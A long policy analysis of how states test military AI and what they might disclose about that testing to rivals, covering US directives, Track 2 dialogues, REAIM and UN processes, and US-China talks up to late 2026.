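The biggest difficulty is that the trials may not match the conditions of use. Suppose the drone fails on 0.2 per cent of flights in clear daylight and 20 per cent at dusk, and that 30 per cent of wartime flights are at dusk and the rest in clear daylight. Its failure rate in war will be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 20, or about 6.1 per cent. If the army tests only in clear daylight, it has a 55 per cent chance of recording no failures in 299 flights. It could then publish a true count that appears to support a failure rate below 1 per cent, although the rate in war would be about six times that.

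The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this problem "unknown performance in untested scenarios", and better arithmetic does not solve it. The department's testing office expects evaluators to judge how far results apply beyond the conditions of a test. Marijan gives the example of a reconnaissance system that has done well in Ukraine and is then sent to a desert. She favours approving a system again before it moves to such a different setting, though she does not expect states to share how they do this.

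The count means little without the test conditions, which are what an enemy most wants to know. The army could partly solve this problem by publishing how it chose the conditions. It could say that its testers drew up a list of conditions from recent operations, that people outside the development team picked the trial flights at random from that list, and that testing starts again when the drone moves to a new region. Other states would then have some reason to think that the trials resembled actual use, without seeing the list. They would still have to trust the army's account, unless someone found a way to check it without exposing the system.

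### The white paper of December 2024

A group of American, Chinese, Indian and European experts has made the fullest attempt to specify what states might publish. They met in a Track 2 dialogue (talks between non-officials) to find out whether the delegations could agree on how to test weapons and related systems in which AI plays a significant part. Earlier meetings had included academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, computing, corporate and legal backgrounds, some of them from Russia. The group completed a white paper in December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion and revision. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises the paper, and the organisation INHR hosts the full version. An undated, unsigned document, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation),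 contains the same 22 practices in the same order, with more detail than the summary.

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) probably describes the same talks, seven months before the experts finished the paper. Its sources were Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and an unnamed former senior American official. They said the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct around 2020. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems*, a draft from a two-year consultation of Chinese, American and other experts, may have come from that work. The group then moved on to testing, and the Americans went to Thailand in May 2024 intending to finalise proposed standards.

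The former official recalled that the Chinese side was inclined to settle big principles first, and that the Americans used role-play to argue for detail. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon to kill a pilot from the other country. The participants quickly saw that in a tense relationship nobody would believe this was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a lot of work on safety standards and openness. This gives a state a reason to disclose its testing that has little to do with racing, because after an accident it will need a record of that work, which takes time to build.

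Acceptable error rates were more contentious. One Chinese participant said that a "75% safety level" was needed, possibly as a joke, and the Americans could hardly believe anyone would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident. Countries can agree that military AI must be safe and still have very different levels of acceptable risk in mind, which is a good reason to publish the criteria as well as the principle.

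Ten of the 22 practices in the white paper concern design and development. The experts want test data from conditions as close as possible to actual deployment, with synthetic data to fill gaps where an enemy prevents collection. Developers should plan for testing from the beginning and choose methods that suit how interpretable the model is. Testing should continue until the system's retirement and cover harsh conditions, rare cases and fail-safe modes. Plans should state when testers will use simulation, how they will validate it, and how results will reach commanders and civilian leaders. Testers should check whether operators can supervise the system under operational conditions, and should give lawyers what they need for a legal review. Where a system includes generative AI, testers should specify "negligible limits" for errors in critical functions and check that the system stays within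 them.

Five more practices cover deployment. Testers should assess the whole system as well as its parts, and look for new hazards before an army moves it to a different setting. They should identify possible catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command and control, using red teams that attack the logic of the design. They should keep checking whether fielded systems meet their goals, and take particular care with any that keep learning in service. Armies should manage the data they collect throughout a system's life.

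The remaining seven practices are for governments, which should draw on civilian standards, consider what role the United Nations should play, and share lessons with one another. They should also consider standards for investigating "high consequence incidents". These would cover which incidents call for an investigation, whether it may go beyond national jurisdiction, how to handle secret information, how to fix the fault and how much to disclose. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop doubted that China or the United States would let the other lead an inquiry into its military, but thought that such standards could be practical and make weapons safer. Governments should disclose some aspects of how they test, and consider which practices might form the basis of a binding agreement. Until they have more experience, they should follow the precautionary principle, meaning "caution,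 pause, and review" when nobody knows the ultimate effects of something new. Hegseth's memo of January 2026, which says that "speed wins", takes the opposite approach.

The longer document recommends that states consider publishing their documentation standards and their policy and doctrine for designing AI-enabled military systems. It also lists the criteria states use to decide how rigorously to test safety-critical components and to judge how severe a possible accident would be. Other items are their standards and procedures for legal reviews, and how they account for AI when assessing the risks of whole systems and groups of systems.

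All of this belongs to the first three disclosure levels. The experts did not ask for numbers of trials or for results, even pooled ones, and they qualified the list with "where possible given national security considerations". More surprisingly, they did not list who has the authority to stop a deployment, even though a state could reveal this with almost no military disadvantage.

The white paper does not bind any government. Horowitz and Scharre had observed that this lack of commitment makes Track 2 talks low-risk but also limits what they can achieve. The paper does show that specialists from rival countries, some with government experience, could agree on a list of things about testing that states might safely consider making public.

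### Are general statements too vague to inform anyone?

An army that does not test its AI rigorously can still claim that it does. If careless armies are as likely as careful ones to make that claim, it is not evidence of rigorous testing. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a policy brief on military AI, ties trust between states to "clear claims, evidence and accountability", and a general policy statement provides at most a claim.

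This objection is correct about the most general statements, but it weakens as statements become more specific, because a careless army finds specific statements harder to make. Suppose a neighbour thinks an army equally likely to be careful or careless, and that nine careful armies in ten would publish a given statement. If nine careless armies in ten would publish it too, the neighbour learns nothing. But suppose only three careless armies in ten would name an independent tester with the power to stop a deployment, since the others would first have to create one or risk being caught in a lie. The statement then raises the probability that the army is careful from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent. The figures are invented, but they suggest judging any disclosure by how awkward it would be for an army that does not test properly.

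The disclosures most worth their military risk are probably who can stop a deployment, what counts as a severe failure, and how many systems failed their tests in the past year. An army without serious testing would struggle to give convincing answers, and an enemy who read them would not learn where to hide a launcher. Spending is also hard to fake. Horowitz and Scharre think public statements about testing carry more weight when a state also invests heavily in test institutions.

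A state is more likely to be caught making a false statement about its testing if outsiders can check it. GAO published its count of the posts that DOT&E had lost, so anyone can compare American statements about independent testing with the number of people left to do it. The same statement deserves less weight when it comes from a country where auditors, legislators and journalists cannot examine the armed forces.

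General statements can also help inside the state that makes them. Horowitz and Scharre note that officials who want more testing can cite a published principle against colleagues who are in a hurry. They add that such statements "ring hollow" when they plainly contradict what the state does, which can damage both its credibility and the norm it claims to support.

A common reporting format would make vagueness easier to spot. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a process to develop common good practices on testing, legal reviews, auditing and reporting. If every state reported under the same headings, other states would notice when one left a heading blank or dropped a figure it had published the year before. An article in The Diplomat (2024) argued that sharing testing standards and procedures was politically achievable for the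 United States and China, partly because the subject was mostly civilian and they could leave security out of the conversation. They could not do that when discussing military systems, so agreeing on the headings alone might take long negotiation.

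## What have governments published and promised about testing military AI?

Governments have no common format for reporting tests of military AI, so each publishes what it chooses. Outsiders can still compare the documents by which of the six disclosure levels each one reaches. The United States has published the most detail, and its main rules for weapons are in a policy first issued in 2012.

### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

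*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the US Department of Defense's latest known policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through rigorous hardware and software checks and then realistic trials, however the department buys them. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour. If developers change a weapon after its first operational tests, testers must confirm that its critical safety features have not deteriorated.

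All of this is policy, the first level of disclosure. The directive also covers the second level, which is who tests and who can stop a deployment. An under secretary oversees developmental testing, DOT&E oversees the standards for operational testing, and the armed services must carry out the tests. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. At the second review, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. A substantial change in the weapon's algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review. A foreign government can therefore find out which officials could refuse to field an American autonomous weapon, and on what grounds.

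The directive gives much less detail on the third level, criteria. Tests must meet a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", and an under secretary oversees work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive contains no threshold. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives. It does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The definition is sensible, but a foreign reader cannot tell whether "acceptable" means one error in 100 engagements or one in a million.

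The directive does not require senior officials to review a weapon used for local defence of a base or crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises it and it targets only objects such as missiles. Patriot would probably qualify for this exception even in automatic mode, so it would still need realistic testing but not the approval of the three officials. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover the reconnaissance drone that labels vehicles or a language model that summarises intelligence for a headquarters, although an error by either could lead to an attack on the wrong target.

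The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, Congress now requires the Pentagon to report waivers of the directive to the congressional defence committees, including a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Other governments do not receive these reports. If Congress published only the number of waivers each year, other governments would learn how often the Pentagon had waived the review, but nothing about any particular weapon.

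In NSPM-11, the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* lists January 2023 as the most recent update. The new version was still pending in late July, when Just Security published Tan's article on its definitions, and apparently had not been publicly announced by early December. The order also requires a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. Yearly revision suits a fast-moving technology, but other states will have less reason to assume that the rules they read last year still apply.

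Congress may make some of the rules harder to change. The directive is departmental policy, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for 2027 that would write the review process into law. The bill would also specify criteria for testing, create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The same year, the Pentagon proposed cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds. The House Armed Services Committee's draft has a section on a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Foreign governments would benefit from the repository or the programme only if American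 officials released some of the data.

### Other national documents

The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025, the source for the stages of testing a drone, is a different sort of disclosure: a manual of more than 130 pages that the department approved for unlimited public distribution. Its opening summary says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The department's answer is to bring testers in early, add mathematical proofs where possible, and check that each requirement is testable before it goes into a contract.

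A foreign specialist could learn a lot from the guidebook about what American testers consider good practice, including kinds of tests that belong to the fourth level. But it describes how test teams might work, not what any of them did. It leaves generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and much of risk management to later editions. The standard test methods that the White House ordered may fill some of these gaps. Officials are to review them "prior to publication, where appropriate", so they may release some and classify others. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for 2026 also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses.

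The Ministry of Defence published the first part of Britain's main document, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so a British version of the reconnaissance drone would fall under it. The ministry requires its main organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI and treats testing as one part of managing a system from planning to disposal. The document discloses policy and some of the people responsible, but not the failure rates that a particular kind of system must stay below, or any test results.

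China has published statements of principle. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. The paper urged countries to make AI safer, more reliable and more controllable, to keep weapons under human control, and to avoid immature technology that could have serious negative consequences. That last point is close to a rule against fielding untested systems. But the paper gives general advice to countries and doesn't describe the PLA's own procedures. The journal articles that Bresnick studied contain more about Chinese worries over testing.

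| Document | Disclosure level | What an outsider still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 | 2, and a little of 3 | What failure rate is acceptable |
| Department of Defense, guidebook of February 2025 | 1, with general advice on 3 and 4 | Whether any programme followed the advice |
| British Joint Service Publication 936 | 2, in part | What a system must achieve to pass |
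| Chinese position paper of 2021 | Below 1 | What the PLA requires of its own testers |

The comparison measures only openness, and a country that publishes nothing may still test carefully. It also understates American disclosure, because DOT&E's annual report to Congress names individual weapons programmes and often describes what went wrong in their tests, leaving more sensitive details to restricted versions. This is a limited form of the sixth level. The report developed as a way for Congress to supervise the Pentagon, not to inform other states, and it covers only the programmes that DOT&E oversees, a number that fell sharply in 2025.

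### What allies share with each other

Allies can share more in private, and the best public evidence that they do comes from AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. In April 2023, the three countries held a joint trial in England of drones and ground vehicles that used AI to find and track military targets. They exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during flight. Later that year, in Australia, they exposed robotic vehicles to jamming and other attacks. Partners in a joint trial see at least some of each other's systems fail, so the three countries must have shared some results. Publicly, the governments described the trials as successes and gave no error rates.

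NATO has published more about principles than about tests. In the AI strategy they adopted in 2021, its members committed to defining each AI application's uses clearly and testing it for those uses throughout its life. The revised strategy of 2024 called for an alliance-wide testing network that would draw on existing test centres. Such a network could let a small member use facilities it could not afford alone, and would give allies a practical reason to agree on methods. But the plan does not show that members have exchanged test results.

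The evidence is weaker still for the AI Partnership for Defense, which the Pentagon started in 2020 with 12 other countries, including Israel, Japan and Sweden. The partners meet to discuss responsible AI and how to adopt it, and their early public statements were about principles and good practice. They may have compared test methods in private. More recently, the White House ordered the Secretary of State to plan how to share with allies what the US learns about threatening foreign AI. The order contains no similar instruction to share what American testers learn about American systems.

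Even extensive exchange of this kind would do little about the problem Horowitz and Scharre described, because allies such as Australia and Britain do not cut testing short out of fear of each other. It can still help protect allied forces from each other's weapons, and allies that have tried common methods could later propose them to other countries.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The United States tried to recruit other countries mainly through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. American officials presented a first version at The Hague in February 2023 and opened a revised one for endorsement that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

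Endorsing states agree that they should subject military AI to "appropriate and rigorous testing" within well-defined uses and throughout its life. They also agree that, for systems that keep learning or updating, they should make sure critical safety features have not deteriorated, for example by monitoring them. The wording closely resembles American policy, so the United States promised little beyond what it had already told its own forces to do. The promise could be a real change for a country with no policy on military AI.

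Endorsers of the Declaration also say they will make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they implement it. Each state decides what is appropriate, and there is no deadline, common form or body to receive the information. When endorsers first met, in March 2024, they formed a working group on assurance, which includes testing. Officials could compare methods there, but the group did not inspect any state's testing. There appears to be no published assessment of whether the endorsers test as they promised.

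A state that has endorsed the Political Declaration and releases nothing about its testing has not clearly broken a promise. Neither the Declaration nor the Helsinki measures of 1975 included verification, but the Helsinki measures called for notice of large manoeuvres, so a neighbour who saw 30,000 soldiers moving without notice knew that something was wrong.

### The summits on responsible military AI

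A separate series of summits began in 2023, when the Netherlands hosted the first meeting on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024, and the third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Companies, academics and campaigners take part alongside governments, and none of the three outcome documents is binding.

Support for the REAIM summit documents has declined. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, reports that more than 50 countries supported the first document and more than 60 the second. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit signed its declaration there, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published in Dawn. RSIS reported 40 signatories later that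 month, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Foreign Ministry, lists 45. They include three nuclear-armed states, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not Russia, India, Israel or some NATO members, such as Poland.

According to RSIS, the two largest military powers, the United States and China, both endorsed the REAIM text of 2023, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 text and neither endorsed the 2026 text. Dawn's report could be read to mean that China never endorsed a REAIM document. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* relays the view of Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, that the United States feared international rules would slow its deployment of AI and erode its lead. This may describe the American attitude to binding rules, but it does not fully explain the refusal to sign a non-binding text. RSIS points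 to worsening relations between the United States and China, new disputes between the United States and Europe, and momentum lost when the summit slipped from 2025 to 2026.

The third document, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), makes specific recommendations on testing. It invites states to build testing into their policies, doctrine and buying procedures, and to certify systems, where appropriate, against requirements that match their benefits and risks. It also says states should tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it. An army that followed this advice could not rely on a drone's certificate for use in Ukraine if it moved the drone to a desert. The document also recommends that the people who will use a system take part in testing it, and that armies keep records of incidents and lessons.

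In a later paragraph on confidence-building measures, REAIM proposes that states voluntarily share information on their policies, governance and oversight, along with their methods for legal reviews and risk assessment, "where consistent with national security". Sharing oversight arrangements would reach the second disclosure level. Test methods are not on the list, although states could discuss them when they exchange "lessons learned and good practices", which the same paragraph encourages. The omission is unexplained, and it is odd in a document that asks states to test. The paragraph also raises the possibility of visits to facilities and centres of excellence, which could show outsiders more than a written policy does.

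*Pathways to Action* has no system for reporting or checking compliance. In 2025, a Global Commission set up through the REAIM process recommended that states create a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts, but the states at A Coruña adopted neither. RSIS thinks they were wary of the cost of running new bodies. After the summit, it was unclear whether there would be a fourth. RSIS argued that any future meeting should work on implementation instead of producing another document.

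### Votes and consultations at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, 79/239, in December 2024, with the United States voting in favour. States then sent in their views for a report that the secretary-general published in 2025. They could describe how they test, but there were no fixed questions on testing, so their answers were hard to compare.

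The second resolution, 80/58, passed in December 2025 by 167 votes to five. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* identifies the opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, which had supported the first resolution the previous year. The United States said that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and objected to the resolution as a first step towards global governance. In theory, the United States could still be open about its testing through other channels, including direct talks with China.

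The Assembly had approved something much milder than control. Its resolution provided for a three-day meeting to exchange views, which the UN's disarmament office was to summarise for the Assembly's session in autumn 2026. The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) describes it as the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices and reports that the United States did not attend. Neither of the two resolutions set a standard for tests or required states to report on them, so states had nothing specific to comply with.

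The Assembly came closer to a demand in a separate resolution on nuclear weapons, also in December 2025, which called for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI. The United Nations counted 118 votes for it, nine against and 44 abstentions. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state opposed it or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. Human control and testing are different safeguards, but the vote suggests that states are least willing to accept outside expectations where an AI error could do the most harm.

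*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, finds that international efforts on AI and security grew in breadth and depth during 2025. The number of forums and subjects did grow, giving states more places to discuss testing, but states made no firmer commitment to disclose it. Over roughly the same period, the United States stopped voting with the majority at the UN and fewer states signed the REAIM document.

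### What officials said they would accept

In late May 2024, the UN's disarmament research institute put a list of possible confidence-building measures to delegates from a selected group of states. The workshop was closed, though all of the UN's regional groups had representatives there. Participants scored 16 options twice, once for acceptability, meaning whether a measure was politically feasible, and once for its expected positive impact. A score of 1 meant none, 2 low, 3 moderate and 4 high. Puscas gives the averages, including these:

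| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly commit to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice and lessons in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold talks between scientific and academic experts | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish general information on how legal reviews are done | 3.0 | 3.3 |
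| Create a UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Sharing good practice in testing tied for third place in acceptability, but nine of the other options scored higher for impact. Participants seem to have considered it easy to accept and moderately useful. As worded, the option lets a state publish good practice without revealing whether its own army follows it, which helps to explain these scores and places the option at or below the first disclosure level. The option on legal reviews would require a state to describe its own process, and it scored half a point lower for acceptability. Puscas links the middling scores for legal reviews to polarised views in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Whatever the reason, the scores cast some doubt on Horowitz and Scharre's choice of openness about legal reviews as their example of what states would tolerate.

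The proposed UN expert group came last on both scales. Puscas suggests that delegates worried about duplicating existing talks and that small delegations lacked the staff for another forum. This fits the Assembly's decision the following year to approve a three-day exchange of views but no permanent body.

The institute invited the participants instead of drawing them at random, so the results are harder to apply to governments in general, and a margin of error would not show how far they do. Puscas presents the numbers only as illustrative and accepts that a larger group might have produced different ones. Small gaps deserve little weight in any case. If 20 people had voted, one person switching from 4 to 1 would have moved an average by 0.15, and six people moving up one step would account for the whole gap between 3.2 and 3.5. A few votes would less easily explain the full-point gap in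 acceptability between sharing good practice in testing and creating an expert group.

Delegates who all rate a measure 4 out of 4 may also disagree about its purpose. In the Geneva talks, according to Puscas, the Non-Aligned Movement and others insisted that confidence-building measures must not replace a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while Russia treated them as worthwhile in their own right. Britain argued that a treaty could not do what these measures do.

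An average also gives every vote the same weight, although testing transparency depends heavily on a few military powers. If 12 of 20 delegates had given a measure a 4, seven had given it a 3, and the delegate from the country with the most advanced military AI had given it a 1, the average would still have been 3.5. The institute did not attribute votes, so outsiders cannot tell whether something like this happened. The votes also came 18 months before the United States opposed the UN resolution, so even an American 4 in May 2024 would be weak evidence of American policy now.

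## What have the United States and China been willing to discuss?

The United States and China both declined to sign the REAIM declaration of February 2026, but Americans and Chinese outside government have discussed AI with each other since 2019, and officials joined in 2024. Since then the two countries' leaders have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly agreed to tell the other how it tests military AI.

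### The Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the Tsinghua side. The dialogue has led to three reports on AI terminology.

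Militaries use AI in so many ways that two rivals could not negotiate about all of them at once. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson looks for a method the United States and China could both use to decide which uses to govern first. She is concerned with crises that begin when an AI system fails or when a government uses one provocatively, and that may escalate when the harmed state responds. She uses "governance" for measures that make such crises less likely and "preparedness" for measures that limit the damage. Sharing information about testing would belong under governance, and a hotline for accidents mostly under preparedness.

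Sisson's most familiar option is to rank uses by risk, meaning the probability of a crisis multiplied by the seriousness of its effects. Suppose an AI early-warning system has a one in 100,000 chance each year of starting a war that kills ten million people, and the reconnaissance drone has a one in ten chance each year of causing a mistaken strike that kills 20. The expected deaths are 100 a year for the early-warning system and two for the drone, so the early-warning system ranks first. These figures are invented, and Sisson points out that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the real ones. If the early-warning system's chance were one in ten million, its expected deaths would fall to one a year and the drone would rank first. Testing could hardly settle which chance is right, because testers would need about 300,000 years of operation without a failure to show with 95 per cent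 confidence that the yearly chance is below one in 100,000.

States could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sisson concedes that a count omits scenarios nobody foresaw, and that forecasts of readiness need constant updating. She sees no reason to trust any one method over the others. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, in a comment published with Sisson's paper, considers readiness perhaps the most practical criterion, though he would also monitor immature technologies that might suddenly come into use. Readiness also suits testing transparency, because information about testing is most useful to another state when a military is about to field a system.

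### What the participants have written about testing

The most specific proposal comes from an American, Colin Kahl, who headed the Pentagon's policy office from 2021 to 2023. In his comment on Sisson's paper, he suggests that the two countries exchange testing principles and document their processes for AI in surveillance, command and control, and weapons, without sharing code. This would probably stay within the first three disclosure levels, as the white paper of December 2024 did. Kahl also suggests that each country announce peacetime exercises that involve drone swarms or other autonomous systems, and afterwards share what it learned about safety. Since at least part of an exercise is visible from outside, the other country could compare the announcement with what it observed.

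The Chinese participants are more cautious. In the 2026 essays, Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, favours "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing", but she lists this separately from confidence-building on military AI and focuses on the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sun thinks that on military questions the governments should build on principles they already share and not rush into substantive military dialogue or technical cooperation. Qi Haotian of Peking University goes furthest. He says that in the future there could perhaps be "limited and localized sharing of testing and validation practices", along with some safety information about algorithms, to reduce the risk of serious misjudgement.

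Qi's essay is also a small piece of evidence that the other side reads published rules. He treats the senior reviews that Directive 3000.09 requires as institutional restraint, while for China he cites general advice to all countries, such as the 2021 position paper. The essay shows that a specialist in Beijing read the American directive and gave the United States some credit for it, but not that Chinese officers find the directive reassuring.

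How much of this reaches governments is uncertain. The Tsinghua centre does research for China's foreign ministry and other ministries, so Chinese officials can easily hear its ideas. Qi writes that Track 2 dialogues have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

### Official talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sun recounts in the Tsinghua essays that they discussed the technology's risks, its global governance and other matters of concern to both. In their public accounts of the meeting, the White House complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry complained about American restrictions. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

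In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun paraphrases this more broadly as nuclear weapons always being under human control. The difference matters for testing because the Lima statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. If an AI system mistook a satellite launch for an attack and a president ordered a nuclear launch in response, a human would still have made that decision, even though the system had failed. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He proposes that the two countries go through these systems step by step to identify where the risks lie, which would bring them much closer to discussing reliability.

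After President Trump returned to office, the two governments said at a leaders' meeting in Busan in 2025 that they would pursue mutually beneficial cooperation on AI. When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the leaders agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai welcomed the agreement as putting AI into "a more pragmatic framework". In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would cover the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

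The talks took place in New York on 20 September, 28 months after Geneva, as part of a round of trade negotiations. *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Vice Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as participants. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesman called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). None of the three officials works in defence, and trade officials are better placed to discuss chips and commercial models than how an army tests a drone.

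Xi's state visit to the United States later that week produced the main agreement. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" with the same purpose, the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for "AI incidents". Neither passage mentions military systems or testing. The September agreements also included a memorandum on military crisis communication, which concerns emergency contact between the armed forces rather than the testing of their equipment.

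Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence," and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The mismatch is probably harmless while the agreement is only a few sentences long. It could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement, because researchers generally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people. Under that definition, a promise about "super intelligence" would not cover the modest vision model in a reconnaissance drone.

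Bessent came closest to promising an exchange about testing in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The phrase "before their release" suggests he meant the models that companies sell. These overlap with military AI, given Hegseth's 30-day goal for adopting commercial models. If American officials explained how developers test a chat model, Chinese officials would learn something about a tool that American officers may soon use, but not whether the Pentagon had tested it for planning strikes.

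Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version would allow a drone to choose each target alone after a general orders an attack, but the first would not.

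Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's own account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the promise would work in practice.

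It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and ways to communicate about them. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. Bessent's remarks after the summit, as AsiaOne reported them, are about the leaders' own meeting and do not mention a separate session. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. In those reported remarks, he did not say who would have attended a session or whether anyone raised the testing of military systems. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

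### Human control, incident channels and testing

News reports often treat all of these contacts as progress on "AI safety", but they concern different things.

| Measure | What the other country would learn | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control | That a person takes part in certain decisions | Leaders' statement on nuclear use in 2024; a wider military promise reported by Bessent in 2026, without published terms |
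| Incident channel | That something has gone wrong, and perhaps why | Agreed in September 2026; no published threshold for using it |
| Information about testing beforehand | How a country checks a system before relying on it | Bessent expected an exchange on advanced models; no known agreement on military systems |

A promise of human control does not make a system reliable. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made the decision to fire. Sun, commenting on Sisson's paper, writes that in many systems nominally under human control, the person gives formal approval but has little real chance to intervene. Without information about trials with representative soldiers, another country cannot tell whether human control is working or whether someone merely presses a button.

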